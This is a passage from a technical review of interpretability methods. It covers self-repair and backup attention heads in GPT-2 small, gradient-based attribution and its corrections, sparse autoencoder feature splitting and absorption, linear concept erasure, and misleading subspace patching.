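The size of a change is the variance of the logit changes across the vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. A uniform shift in the logits doesn't count, since it would not affect the probabilities. When the known set is three name movers, GPT-2 small has 141 other heads, so the method needs 283 ablated runs per prompt. The growth in a head's effect combines its interactions with every subset of the known set, so the method does not measure pairwise, three-way and four-way interactions separately.

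The paper justifies the second round of ablations with a small example in which the output is y = q + (1 − q)b, where q is 1 while the known set works and 0 once it is removed. The backup component, b, outputs 1, as does component n, which has no influence on y. In the intact network, q is 1, so y is 1 regardless of b. Components b and n then have the same output, and both have zero gradient and zero ablation effect, so no score based on these measurements can distinguish them. After the known set is removed, y equals b, so ablating b lowers y by 1, while ablating n still has no effect.

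Other measurements can sometimes separate the two. For example, if a corrupted input sets both q and b to 0, denoising b raises y from 0 to 1.

### How well the method finds the known backups

The experimenters tested whether the method would rank the eight documented backups above the other heads. They report the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head, so 0.5 is chance. The method scored 0.941. The best score based on gradients or single ablations in the intact network was 0.665, and measuring effects only after removing the name movers gave 0.758. Most of the improvement over the intact-network score therefore comes from comparing effects before and after the removal.

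Although the AUC was 0.941, the top eight heads included only four of the documented backups, and the top twenty included about six. Some measurements on the intact network also identify backups better than gradients do. Ranking heads by how closely the size of their output tracks that of the name movers gave an AUC of 0.93, and ranking them by their attention to the correct name gave 0.96. Real backups are partly active, so they are easier to find than the fully dormant backup in the proof. But both rankings require knowing the name movers or what they attend to.

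The labels could have favoured the method, because Wang and colleagues had identified the backups by ablating the name movers. The experimenters therefore made a second list using only the intact network, choosing heads that attend to the correct name and can copy it but contribute little. Three of the five heads on this list are documented backups. Conditional co-ablation scored 0.983 on this list, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

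Finding the backup heads depends on ablating the heads they stand in for, not just on doing enough damage. To test this, the experimenters searched 5,000 random groups of three heads and picked the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. With these groups as the known set, the average AUC was only 0.40.

The experimenters tested whether the selected heads are responsible for the repair by ablating the name movers and freezing eight heads at their outputs from the intact run. Freezing the documented backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.57, and freezing the method's top eight lowered it by 0.90. Freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27, with a wide spread.

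However, a large loss in this test does not show that the frozen heads are backups. Freezing the eight heads picked by the best gradient score produced a loss of 1.36, although none of them is a documented backup. This is probably because freezing also prevents negative heads from reducing their suppression. For example, a ranking by growth in direct effect often selects negative head 10.7, and freezing that ranking's top eight heads produced a loss of 1.62.

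The experimenters also removed the name movers together with the method's top eight heads, and compared the result with removing the name movers and the documented backups. The two logit differences were 0.99 apart on an average prompt, compared with 1.24 when they removed eight random heads instead of the method's eight. This modest advantage suggests that the method's set overlaps with the documented backups but does not reproduce their role exactly.

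The method's main limitation is that the analyst must supply the first set. This set can be incomplete, since one name mover was enough for an AUC of 0.94, but it should not include the wrong heads. Adding four heads from outside the circuit to the three name movers reduced the AUC to 0.74. The method therefore helps to complete a partly known circuit, but an analyst who missed the main components because their backups hid them has no first set to give it.

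Documented backups exist only for IOI in GPT-2 small. In eight other models, the experimenters removed four induction heads and used the method to choose ten more. In every model, removing these ten did more damage than removing ten random heads. But removing heads chosen by the corrected gradient score did slightly more damage on average than removing those the method chose, so the method's large advantage in finding the IOI backups may not carry over to other circuits.

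### Some backups that barely respond

Vaidyanathan and colleagues also removed the three name movers together and measured each backup's total effect again. A positive value means that ablating the head lowers the logit difference.

| Head | What it does in the intact model | Effect with name movers | Effect without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.10 | Acts like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| 10.1 | Acts like a name mover | 0.11 | 0.13 |
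| 9.0 | Acts like a name mover | −0.02 | −0.02 |
| 10.6 | Acts like a name mover | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| 10.2 | Copies both names | 0.05 | 0.31 |
| 11.9 | Copies both names | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 9.7 | Attends to the second "John" | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| 11.2 | Copies the first "John" | −0.36 | 0.24 |

The first three heads barely change. Among the backups, the largest increases come from 10.2 and from 11.2, which normally favours the wrong name. The negative name mover 10.7 changes more than any backup, from −1.25 to +0.27.

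The average effect of a backup rises in both the table, from 0.06 to 0.19, and *Conditional Co-Ablation*, from 0.05 to 0.10, although the two sets of results seem to conflict. *Conditional Co-Ablation* does not break its average down by head, so the same three heads may have stayed flat there too.

If they did not, the replacement value could be responsible. *Conditional Co-Ablation* mainly used zeros, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues used each head's output on a matched prompt with three unrelated names. Such an output might preserve the supposed signal that keeps backups inactive, but it can't keep all of them inactive, because heads 10.2 and 11.2 responded strongly. *Conditional Co-Ablation* also found AUCs of 0.96 to 0.97 when it used means, resampled outputs and random noise, so its ranking does not depend on zeros. But its resampled outputs came from other IOI prompts, where one name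 is still repeated, and an AUC does not measure how much any single head's effect grew.

The difference between direct and total effects could also matter, because Wang and colleagues chose the backups by their direct effects after ablating the name movers. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, the backups' direct contributions grew by 0.14 per head, but their total effects grew by only 0.06. When an experimenter also ablates a backup, later heads and the normalization can make up part of that loss. A head such as 9.0, with two layers after it, could therefore contribute more directly to the answer without becoming more necessary.

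The two papers also measure different things. Conditional co-ablation counts any change in the output probabilities. For every documented backup, less than 1% of the measured change was along the difference between the two names. A head can therefore rank high without affecting the logit difference more than before.

The published results do not show which of these explanations is right. Finding out would require measuring the direct and total effects of heads 10.10, 10.1 and 9.0 on the same prompts with both replacement values.

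### Ablating more heads can do less damage

Using the same matched prompts, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The larger ablation did less damage on 860 of the 1,000 prompts, so a few extreme cases do not explain the result.

Ablating only the 118 heads outside the circuit lowered the logit difference by 1.44. The interaction between the two groups is therefore 3.68 − 4.75 − 1.44, or about −2.5. The other heads help on balance while the circuit is intact, but once it is ablated they push the model toward the wrong name, and ablating them too raises the logit difference by about 1.1.

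Ablating more components does not always cause more damage, which complicates the search for redundancy. A group can contain backups and still have a negative interaction overall if other members become harmful when the rest are missing. To find the backups, an experimenter would have to test smaller groups of components suspected of sharing a function, as Wang and colleagues did.

### Why gradient shortcuts miss redundancy

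Even single ablations are expensive in a large model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a prompt of 1,024 tokens, and testing each one takes a separate run. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from two forward runs and one backward run:

estimated effect = (replacement value − intact value) · gradient

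The gradient describes how the output responds to a very small change in one component while the others stay intact. Consider a smooth OR gate, y = a + b − ab, with a and b both equal to 1. The gradient for a is 1 − b, which is 0, and the same holds for b. Both gradients are therefore 0 even though removing both components lowers y from 1 to 0. Only a second-order gradient would detect this interaction, which comes from the term −ab. Such gradients need too much memory and computation for large models, according to *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025).

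Gradients can also make a redundant component look important. If a backup responds only when much of the component's contribution is lost, a very small change doesn't activate it, so the gradient reflects that contribution without the compensation. The heads Ye studied had large gradients, but these measured sensitivity to changes in a head's weights, not the estimated effect of replacing its output.

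Kramár and colleagues correct two errors that make attribution patching miss components. One occurs in attention, where a head uses the softmax function to convert scores into weights that add up to 1. Softmax is nearly flat when one weight is close to 1. Suppose a position has a weight of 0.999 and the replacement lowers the position's score by 10. The gradient predicts that the weight will fall by 0.01, but it actually falls by 0.96. To correct this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network.

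The other error occurs when direct and indirect effects nearly cancel, as they do under strong self-repair. If a component has a direct effect of 2 and an indirect effect of −1.8, its total effect is 0.2. Overestimating the indirect effect by 10% gives −1.98, which shrinks the estimated total to 0.02. Kramár and colleagues' correction, GradDrop, repeats the backward run once for each layer and blocks the gradient through that layer, which has the same effect as freezing it. If the blocked layer produces the entire indirect effect, the estimate becomes 2. GradDrop then averages the absolute values of all the estimates so they cannot cancel.

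These corrections mostly bring the gradient estimate closer to the result of a real single ablation. They can't reveal a dormant backup, because a real single ablation doesn't either. GradDrop is the gradient score that reached only 0.665 in the search for the IOI backups.

Edin and colleagues instead try to estimate the effect of changing several things together. They focus on redundancy inside a single attention head, which they call attention self-repair. Suppose a head gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and almost 0 to three positions with values 1, 1 and 0, so its output is 1. If an experimenter ablates the first attention score, softmax moves the weight to the second position, which has the same value, and the output is still 1. The output changes only if the experimenter ablates both scores.

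The gradient has the same blind spot. Let sⱼ be the weight on position j and gⱼ the output's sensitivity to that weight. The gradient for the attention score is:

gradient for score j = sⱼ × sum over other positions k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

In the example, the first two positions have equal sensitivities, so their difference is 0, and the third has almost no weight. Edin and colleagues recompute softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass to make the weights more even. If the weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, the gradient for the first score is 0.4 × 0.2 × (1 − 0) = 0.08. The third position now has enough weight for the gradient to reflect the difference in sensitivity between it and the first two. They developed this correction by trial, looking for a gradient that best matched the effect of ablating several scores together.

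Edin and colleagues also hold the normalization scale constant, which removes the compensation that Rushing and Nanda found in normalization. They also prevent double counting where a component affects both factors of a product. For example, if x falls from 3 to 0, the product 4x × 5x falls by 180, but the gradient predicts a fall of 360, so they halve the gradient.

With all three corrections, they report the best results so far on the circuit-finding part of the MIB benchmark. That benchmark measures how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour, so a high score doesn't show that the method finds dormant backups. The temperature correction acts within one head's attention, and a later head that is inactive in the intact run can still have a gradient of zero.

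Gradients can find such heads if the experimenter first removes the components they back up. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that ranking heads by the difference in their GradDrop scores before and after ablating the name movers raised the AUC from 0.665 to 0.938. This nearly matches the 0.941 from real ablations, but both methods require knowing in advance which heads are the name movers.

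## Redundancy among learned features

Like ablating an attention head, ablating a learned feature can mislead because the same information may also be present in other features, in later layers, or in a part of the activation that no feature describes.

### Ablating one unit of a sparse autoencoder

Many learned features come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, trained SAEs on the small language model Pythia-70M, with 64 times as many units as the activation has dimensions. For an activation x:

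x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Each unit i has a fixed direction vᵢ and an activation fᵢ, which measures how strongly the unit is present on the current input. The vector b is constant, and ε is the reconstruction error, the part of x that the units fail to reproduce. An encoder computes the activations from x and sets most of them to zero. Training minimizes the squared size of ε plus a penalty on the total activation, so that only a few units are active at once.

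To ablate unit i, the experimenter sets fᵢ to zero and leaves the rest of the sum unchanged, including ε. This is the same as subtracting fᵢvᵢ from the original activation, the form *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) uses for a set of units. Without ε, the measured drop would also include the damage from the SAE's imperfect reconstruction. Zero is a less disruptive replacement value here than for an attention head, because a typical unit is inactive on most inputs. But any information about the concept in ε remains in the activation after the ablation.

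Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the activation. One unit carries 0.5 of it, a second unit 0.3, and the error term 0.2. The network's readout rises with the total strength but saturates at 0.5:

| Removed | Strength left | Output | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| First unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second unit | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both units | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Both units and the error term | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

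Each unit looks irrelevant when ablated alone. Removing both lowers the output by 60%, and the remaining 40% comes through the error term. If the experimenter had dropped the error term at the outset, the starting strength would be 0.8, and removing the first unit would lower the output from 0.5 to 0.3, which would make that unit look important.

The misleading result occurs only when the SAE divides the concept into 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and the network's readout saturates. If a single unit carried the whole concept, ablating it would bring the output to 0. If the readout did not saturate, ablating the two units separately would lower the output by 0.5 and 0.3.

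### Splitting and absorption

A concept that has one unit in a small SAE often has several more specific units in a larger one, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) looked for feature splitting by having Gemma-2-2B name the first letter of a word. In one SAE, they found separate units for tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and an uppercase "L".

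They detect splits by training a classifier on the best k units and checking whether adding one more unit improves its F1 score, which combines the share of detections that are right with the share of cases detected. Their threshold is a rise of 0.03. For "L", the rise from adding the second unit was well above this threshold. Splitting was more common in SAEs with fewer active units per token. *Tree SAE* (2026) still uses the same test and threshold.

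The effect of ablating one part of a concept depends on whether the other parts are active at the same time. Only one of the two "L" units should be active on a given token, so ablating that unit reveals its full effect there. Averaged over both kinds of token, however, each unit's effect is only part of the concept's effect. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, found a more extreme case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during", and no feature was active on all twelve. The features also became more specific as the dictionary grew.

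Features that each represent part of a concept can also be active at the same time. When Ameisen and colleagues gave a smaller, 18-layer model a prompt containing the word "Digital", three features responded to that word, each covering different cases and contexts. All three fed the same later features, which used only the fact that the word starts with "D". Ablating one of the three leaves the other two in place, as in the example with two units.

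Absorption is harder to notice. In another Gemma SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a unit that seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. It was active on most tokens starting with "S", but not on "short", where a unit for that word was active instead, although the model can spell "short". The "short" unit's direction was only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the main unit's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it supplied a similar amount of information about the first letter.

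On the token "short", ablating the "starts with S" unit changes nothing because its activation is already zero. A researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the first letter there. Chanin and colleagues found that ablating the "short" unit had a much larger effect than ablating any other unit. After they removed the "starts with S" direction from that unit's contribution, ablating the rest had no significant effect.

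The sparsity penalty explains why training produces such units. Let p₁₁ be the share of inputs with both the general and the specific feature, and p₁₀ the share with only the general one. The specific feature never occurs alone, just as "short" never occurs without starting with "S". If the specific unit takes over a fraction δ of the general direction, the average total activation of the two units is:

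cost = p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

In a toy model from Chanin and colleagues, the general feature occurs on 25% of inputs and the specific one on 5%. The SAE then activates an average of 0.05 × 2 + 0.20 = 0.30 latents per input without absorption and 0.25 with full absorption. It reconstructs the input perfectly in both cases, so the sparsity penalty makes training favour absorption.

Under full absorption, ablating both units does not help, because on the input "short" it has the same effect as ablating the "short" unit alone. The experimenter has to find out which specific units have absorbed the concept. Under partial absorption, both units carry some of the concept on the same input. This happened when Chanin and colleagues let the strength of the general feature vary. The general feature's unit stayed active alongside the specific one, but at 0.22 instead of 1.

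They measured absorption in real models by finding tokens whose first letter a linear classifier identified correctly but on which the expected units did not activate. They counted a case as absorption if a single other unit's direction partly aligned with the classifier's and ablating that unit had a much larger effect than ablating any of the rest. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. The count is probably too low because it excludes partial absorption and cases where several units represent the concept together.

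### Repetition in later layers

Splitting and absorption divide a concept among features within one activation, but the same concept can also appear in later layers or at another token. Chanin and colleagues could not measure absorption past layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because attention had already copied information about the word's first letter to the end of the prompt. Ablating a unit at the original word in those later layers had little effect, whatever the unit represented.

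Ameisen and colleagues found similar features repeated across layers on the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". They used a separate transcoder for each layer, which is a dictionary that reads the MLP's input and reproduces its output from a few active features. The resulting explanation contained a path of seven features, all for Copenhagen. Ablating a feature late in such a path would probably have little effect, since the earlier ones have already written the same information into the residual stream. Ablating the first would have more effect if the later ones depend on it.

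Ameisen and colleagues then used a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the outputs of that MLP layer and all later ones. The Copenhagen features collapsed into layer 1. This gives the experimenter one thing to ablate instead of seven, but it doesn't prove that the network itself computes the concept only once. They describe Copenhagen and Denmark features that reinforce each other across layers in the layer-by-layer version. If the network does the same, the simpler explanation omits a real mechanism.

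### Information left in the reconstruction error

Even if an experimenter ablates every unit related to a concept, the error term remains. In Marks and colleagues' SAEs, it accounted for 1% to 15% of the variance of the activations. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels and Smith (2024) predicted about half of the error vector with a linear function of the original activation, so concepts present in the activation may also be present in the error.

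Marks and colleagues treat the errors as components of their circuits and call them error nodes. They estimate the effect of replacing the value of each feature and each error, and keep the ones with large effects. An error node in the circuit shows that something the dictionary failed to describe matters at that point, but not what that something represents.

They tested these circuits on subject–verb agreement, where Pythia-70M must choose between forms such as "is" and "are". Fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the model's performance. Removing the residual stream's error nodes from the circuits severely disrupted the model, while removing those of the attention and MLP layers disrupted it less.

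Marks and colleagues also ablated the circuit while leaving the rest of the model intact, including every error term. Removing only a few nodes eliminated performance on the task. The errors were therefore necessary for normal performance but could not produce the right verb on their own. This is good evidence against a complete backup in the error terms for this task, but it doesn't extend to inputs that the dictionary describes badly. When Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku refused an obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes at the obfuscated words were error nodes, so there were almost no features to ablate there.

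### Erasing a concept without a dictionary

In the example with two units, an experimenter who knew the concept's direction could delete it from the activation, removing the contributions of both units and the error term at once. Linear concept erasure takes this approach, using inputs labelled with the concept to find what to delete.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to predict a concept, deletes the directions the classifier relies on, and repeats the process on what is left. One round often fails to remove the concept completely. Suppose activations have two coordinates, and their averages are (1, 1) when the concept is present and (−1, −1) when it is absent. The noise has a variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second, so the best classifier gives the first coordinate nine times as much weight. Deleting the classifier's direction, (9, 1), leaves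 only the perpendicular direction, where the averages are still +0.88 and −0.88. With normally distributed noise and equally common classes, a new classifier would be right about 62% of the time. A second round would delete this direction too, along with any other information in it.

*LEACE* (2023) introduces a method of the same name (least-squares concept erasure) that avoids the repeated rounds. It rests on a proof that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess exactly when every class has the same average activation. In the example, the averages differ only along (1, 1), so one deletion is enough. The general formula is:

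erased x = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here μ is the average activation. W rescales the activations so that every direction has equal variance and no two are correlated, P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling.

INLP guarantees only that the directions it deleted are gone, so the experimenter has to check whether other directions still encode the concept. LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can detect the concept in the edited activations, as long as the data follow the distribution used to fit LEACE. It also makes the smallest average squared change of any linear edit (with a constant shift allowed) that achieves this. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that deleting a concept's steering direction is a special case of LEACE if the activations have zero mean and equal variance in all directions. Real activations don't generally meet these conditions, so deleting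 the steering direction may change them more than necessary.

*LEACE* compares the two methods by erasing part-of-speech information, with 18 categories, from BERT, a 2018 language model. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still predict parts of speech better than by always guessing the most common category. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. When each method was applied to one layer at a time, INLP caused the most damage at layer 6 and LEACE at layer 11, so the choice of method changed which layer seemed to rely most on parts of speech.

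Neither method guarantees that the rest of the network can no longer recover the concept. Suppose an activation is 0 when the concept is absent, and +1 or −1 with equal probability when it is present. The average activation is 0 in both cases, so LEACE has nothing to remove, but a nonlinear layer can recover the concept from the activation's absolute value. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) states this limitation and therefore also tests erasure with nonlinear classifiers. Later layers may also recover the concept from token positions that the experimenter did not edit.

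To deal with repetition across layers, *LEACE* applies its erasure method to the input of every layer. It fits each edit on activations already changed by the earlier edits, because edits fitted separately on the intact model might fail to erase the concept. Erasing the concept this way raised LLaMA-7B's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. An older erasure method raised it to 3.24, which *LEACE* attributes to collateral damage.

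LEACE can also do damage beyond removing the target information. It raised Pythia-12B's loss from 0.62 to 3.20, while a predictor using only token frequencies would have a loss of 2.66. A model that had only lost information should be able to do at least that well. Some of the increase must therefore come from the edited activations giving later layers wrong information or disrupting their computation, as Li and Janson found with other replacement values.

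### Holding layers fixed in circuit tracing

Ameisen and colleagues deal with split features by grouping those that play the same role on a prompt, such as the three for "Digital". They call each group a supernode and change all its features at once. They group the features by hand because no automatic method they tried covered every kind of group they needed.

A cross-layer feature writes to many layers, so researchers also have to choose where to intervene. In constrained patching, they change the feature's contribution to each MLP output over a range of layers and keep the rest of those outputs at their values from the intact run. They then run the model on from the last layer in the range, so MLP layers after the range can respond to the change but those inside it cannot. Attention patterns stay fixed throughout.

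This is a form of freezing, and it can hide real effects as well as compensation. In the prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", the features for "Analytics" help produce the acronym "DAG" mainly through other features in layer 13 and later. If the range includes those later features, they keep their original values and the intervention has a smaller effect. Fixed attention patterns also prevent repair through redirected attention, the kind seen in the backup name movers.

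Ameisen and colleagues usually reverse the sign of a feature's activation instead of setting it to zero, and they link this choice to the variance their dictionary does not explain. In the example with two units, reversing both changes their combined contribution from 0.8 to −0.8. Adding the 0.2 in the error term gives a total strength of −0.6, so the intervention does more than remove the concept, which would require a contribution of only −0.2. For each group, they also choose the range of layers whose last layer gives the largest effect on the output. The results are therefore a better test of whether a group influences the output in the predicted direction than of how much the intact model depends on it.

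The method can still distinguish parallel paths from redundant ones. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Ameisen and colleagues found one path from the athlete's name and another from the word "sport". Suppressing the features on either path strongly affected the score of "basketball" but had less effect on the features on the other path, so the two paths work in parallel and neither compensates for the loss of the other.

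A feature that is inactive in the intact run is harder to find, because attribution graphs show only active features by default. Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that a single ablation would activate. Conditional co-ablation runs a similar search over attention heads, but a search over features would be much larger, because a dictionary can have tens of millions of them.

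### Redundancy in the network and in the dictionary

Replacing the dictionary while keeping the network fixed helps to show whether redundancy comes from the dictionary or the network. *Beyond Redundancy* (2025) measures the share of SAE units that nearly duplicate another unit, meaning that their directions have a cosine similarity above 0.9. One change to the SAE's design cut this share by more than half in one setting. The network had not changed, so the duplicates that disappeared came from the dictionary.

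A dictionary can also make single ablations look too damaging. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines "tiles", units that jointly reconstruct the direction in which a model's activations vary most. Only 0.0% to 2.6% of tiles recurred in another SAE trained on the same model. Tiles made up about 1% of the units in use, but their share of the total ablation effect was 2 to 66 times as large.

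Suppose two tiles contribute (3, 2) and (3, −2), which sum to (6, 0) because the second coordinates cancel. Ablating the first leaves (3, −2), which contains a −2 that was never in the activation. Ablating both would leave no stray second coordinate. To test whether real ablations break cancellations like this, the experimenters removed only the part of a unit's contribution that was perpendicular to the dominant direction. In four models, this reproduced 88% to 100% of the average damage from ablating the whole unit, measured on the 50 units they selected. Much of the damage that makes such units seem important may therefore come from breaking a cancellation that the dictionary created.

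Direct comparisons of single and joint ablation can mislead if "redundancy" is used in more than one sense. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) studies a network trained on the gene activity of individual cells. In an early test of 20 pairs of SAE features, the joint effect was always smaller than the sum of the separate effects, with a median ratio of 0.74. The experimenters then ablated eight groups of three related features in every combination, on 200 cells per group.

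If that ratio is the joint effect divided by the sum, two features that each have an effect of 1 would have a joint effect of 1.48. The interaction is then negative, whereas it is positive in the two-unit example. The single-cell features overlap in what they affect, or depend on each other, but they do not hide each other's importance. Adding their separate effects would overstate how much the network relies on them.

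Ablating a small group of features together can have a large effect in language models. *Sparse Feature Circuits* describes a classifier that was meant to predict a person's profession but had learned to rely on gender. After the experimenters ablated the features that a human judged irrelevant to profession, the classifier's agreement with gender fell from 87.4% to 54.0% on balanced data, where chance is 50%. Little of the gender signal that the classifier used can have remained in the other features or the error terms.

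*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) reports a similarly large effect on a task that a model learns from examples in its prompt. Ablating nine selected features reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4%. Ablating random groups of nine, matched for how often and how strongly they were active, left accuracy at 93.6% on average, so the amount of activation removed doesn't explain the loss. Because the nine selected features were ablated together, the result doesn't show whether one of them caused most of the loss or whether they could compensate for one another.

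The spread of information across units also depends on how the SAE was trained. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests a classifier that recognizes actions from SAE features. With a standard SAE, removing the classifier's 50 most heavily weighted features lowered accuracy only from 19.1% to 16.3%. With an SAE whose training encouraged the same features to stay active across consecutive frames, removing the top 500 lowered accuracy from 19.3% to 8.5%. The paper attributes this fragility to the classifier's heavy reliance on a small set of features. These tests measure what the classifier needs from the SAE, not redundancy in the video model's own computation.

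*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) offers a more direct way to separate feature splitting by the SAE from redundancy in the network. It trains two SAEs on the same layer of an image model from different random seeds, pairs up their features, and checks whether ablating a feature changes the model's output in the same way as ablating its partner. Since one SAE may split a feature that the other keeps whole, it also tests groups of up to eight features as substitutes. If a group reproduces an effect that no single partner does, the split comes from the SAE. Redundancy in the network and any repair by later layers should appear with either SAE, because both pass their edited activations to the same network.

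## Interventions that activate pathways the network does not use

Self-repair and redundancy make a working part of a network look unimportant, but an intervention can also make an idle part look important. The intervention can have a large effect because it creates activations that ordinary inputs never produce, and the rest of the network responds to them. Spoofing by a replacement value can cause this when an experimenter replaces a component's whole output. The risk is greater when researchers patch only one direction within a component, because an algorithm can search through countless directions for one that gives the desired result.

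### Patching along one direction

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied this kind of patching. Let h be the activation in the run that the experimenter changes, h′ the activation on another input, and v a direction of length 1. Then:

patched h = h + (v · h′ − v · h) v

The patched activation matches h′ along v and h in every perpendicular direction. If the output changes as though the input had a different value of some feature, that does not by itself show that the network represents the feature along v.

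A successful patch requires only that the two activations differ along the direction v and that a change along v can affect the output. These properties can come from two unrelated parts of v. One part may track the feature without affecting anything later, which Makelov and colleagues call causally disconnected. The other may be dormant, meaning that activations hardly vary along it on ordinary inputs but would affect the output if they did.

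One example is a network that turns an input x into three hidden units, (x, 0, x), and combines them with the output weights (0, 2, 1). The output is 0 · x + 2 · 0 + 1 · x = x. The first unit is disconnected because its output weight is 0, the second is dormant because its activation is always 0, and the third passes x to the output.

Suppose an experimenter patches from an input x′ into a run on x along the direction (1, 1, 0). Scaled to length 1, this is (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). The two activations differ along it by (x′ − x)/√2, so the patch adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two units:

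patched h = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

output = 2 · (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

The output is the same as if the input had been x′, although the third unit still holds x. With x = 1 and x′ = 5, different patches give these results:

| What the experimenter patches | Hidden units | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units in full | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
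| Direction (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |

Patching both idle units in full doesn't change the output, but patching only along the direction of their sum works as well as patching the third unit. The first unit's activation differs between the two inputs, but the output doesn't depend on that unit. Patching along the sum adds half of this difference to the second unit, which does affect the output.

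Freezing later components would not correct this error. The toy network has no later components that could respond, and the misleading effect comes entirely from the value the experimenter inserted.

Whether a pathway is idle also depends on the inputs. The backup name movers, for example, sometimes copy names outside the IOI task. A patch that activates such a pathway could show something the network does on other inputs, but not how it does the task under study.

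### Name order in GPT-2 small

The MLP layers of a transformer have many disconnected directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons, but its output to the residual stream has only 768 dimensions. At least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activity, three quarters of the total, therefore have no effect on the layer's output.

Makelov and colleagues looked for a misleading direction in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from this MLP to the IOI task. The feature was whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening clause, the main information the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers.

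They searched for the direction with distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to find a direction along which patching makes the model behave as if the feature had changed. They trained one direction in the MLP's hidden activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8, and tested both on new names, objects and sentence templates.

They then split each direction into a connected part, which can affect later computation, and a disconnected part, which cannot. For the MLP, the output weights determine the split exactly. In the residual stream, every direction can affect some later component, so they instead based the split on the directions that the name movers read. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

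| What the experimenters patched | MLP of layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Connected part only | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part only | 0% | 13.9% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, patching the trained direction, its connected part or the whole activation has similar effects. In the MLP, leaving out the disconnected part removes most of the effect, and patching the whole activation slightly helps the model choose the right name. Similarly, patching both idle units in full has no effect in the toy network.

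Makelov and colleagues also compared the MLP's output before and after the patch. Along the direction that the name movers read, the output normally depended only weakly on the order of the names, but the patch made that dependence strong. The patch had therefore created a signal that the layer does not normally produce.

Makelov and colleagues ran an MLP with random weights alongside the real one, trained a direction to patch in it, and added the resulting change in its output to the real MLP's output. This reduced the logit difference more than the original patch had. The original patch therefore worked because of the layer's position in the network rather than its learned weights.

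The experimenters expect such directions to be common, although they tested only two tasks. When two components communicate through the residual stream, any MLP layer between them also receives the signal, and its neurons will usually reflect it. The layer's output weights can also write in any direction of the residual stream, including the one that the later component reads. A search can therefore find a direction that combines the two, even if the layer plays no role in the task. Searching for a larger subspace does not avoid the problem. A 100-dimensional patch in layer 8 reduced the logit difference by 62%, but by only 17% after the experimenters separated the connected and disconnected parts and patched both in full.

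### Factual recall and model editing

The second task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL, with 40 pairs of facts from eight types of relation. For each pair, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to make the model give one fact's answer to the other's prompt, such as "Rome" after "The Eiffel Tower is in". The patches often succeeded, but the effect disappeared when they patched only the connected part. Patching the whole MLP activation had a negligible effect on the logit difference between the two answers.

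This affects how researchers interpret ROME, a method that changes a fact by making a small edit to one MLP layer's output weights. For layers 20 to 35, Makelov and colleagues could closely approximate these edits with an intervention along a single direction. They measured success as the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. When they removed the disconnected part of the direction, this ratio was always below 0.001.

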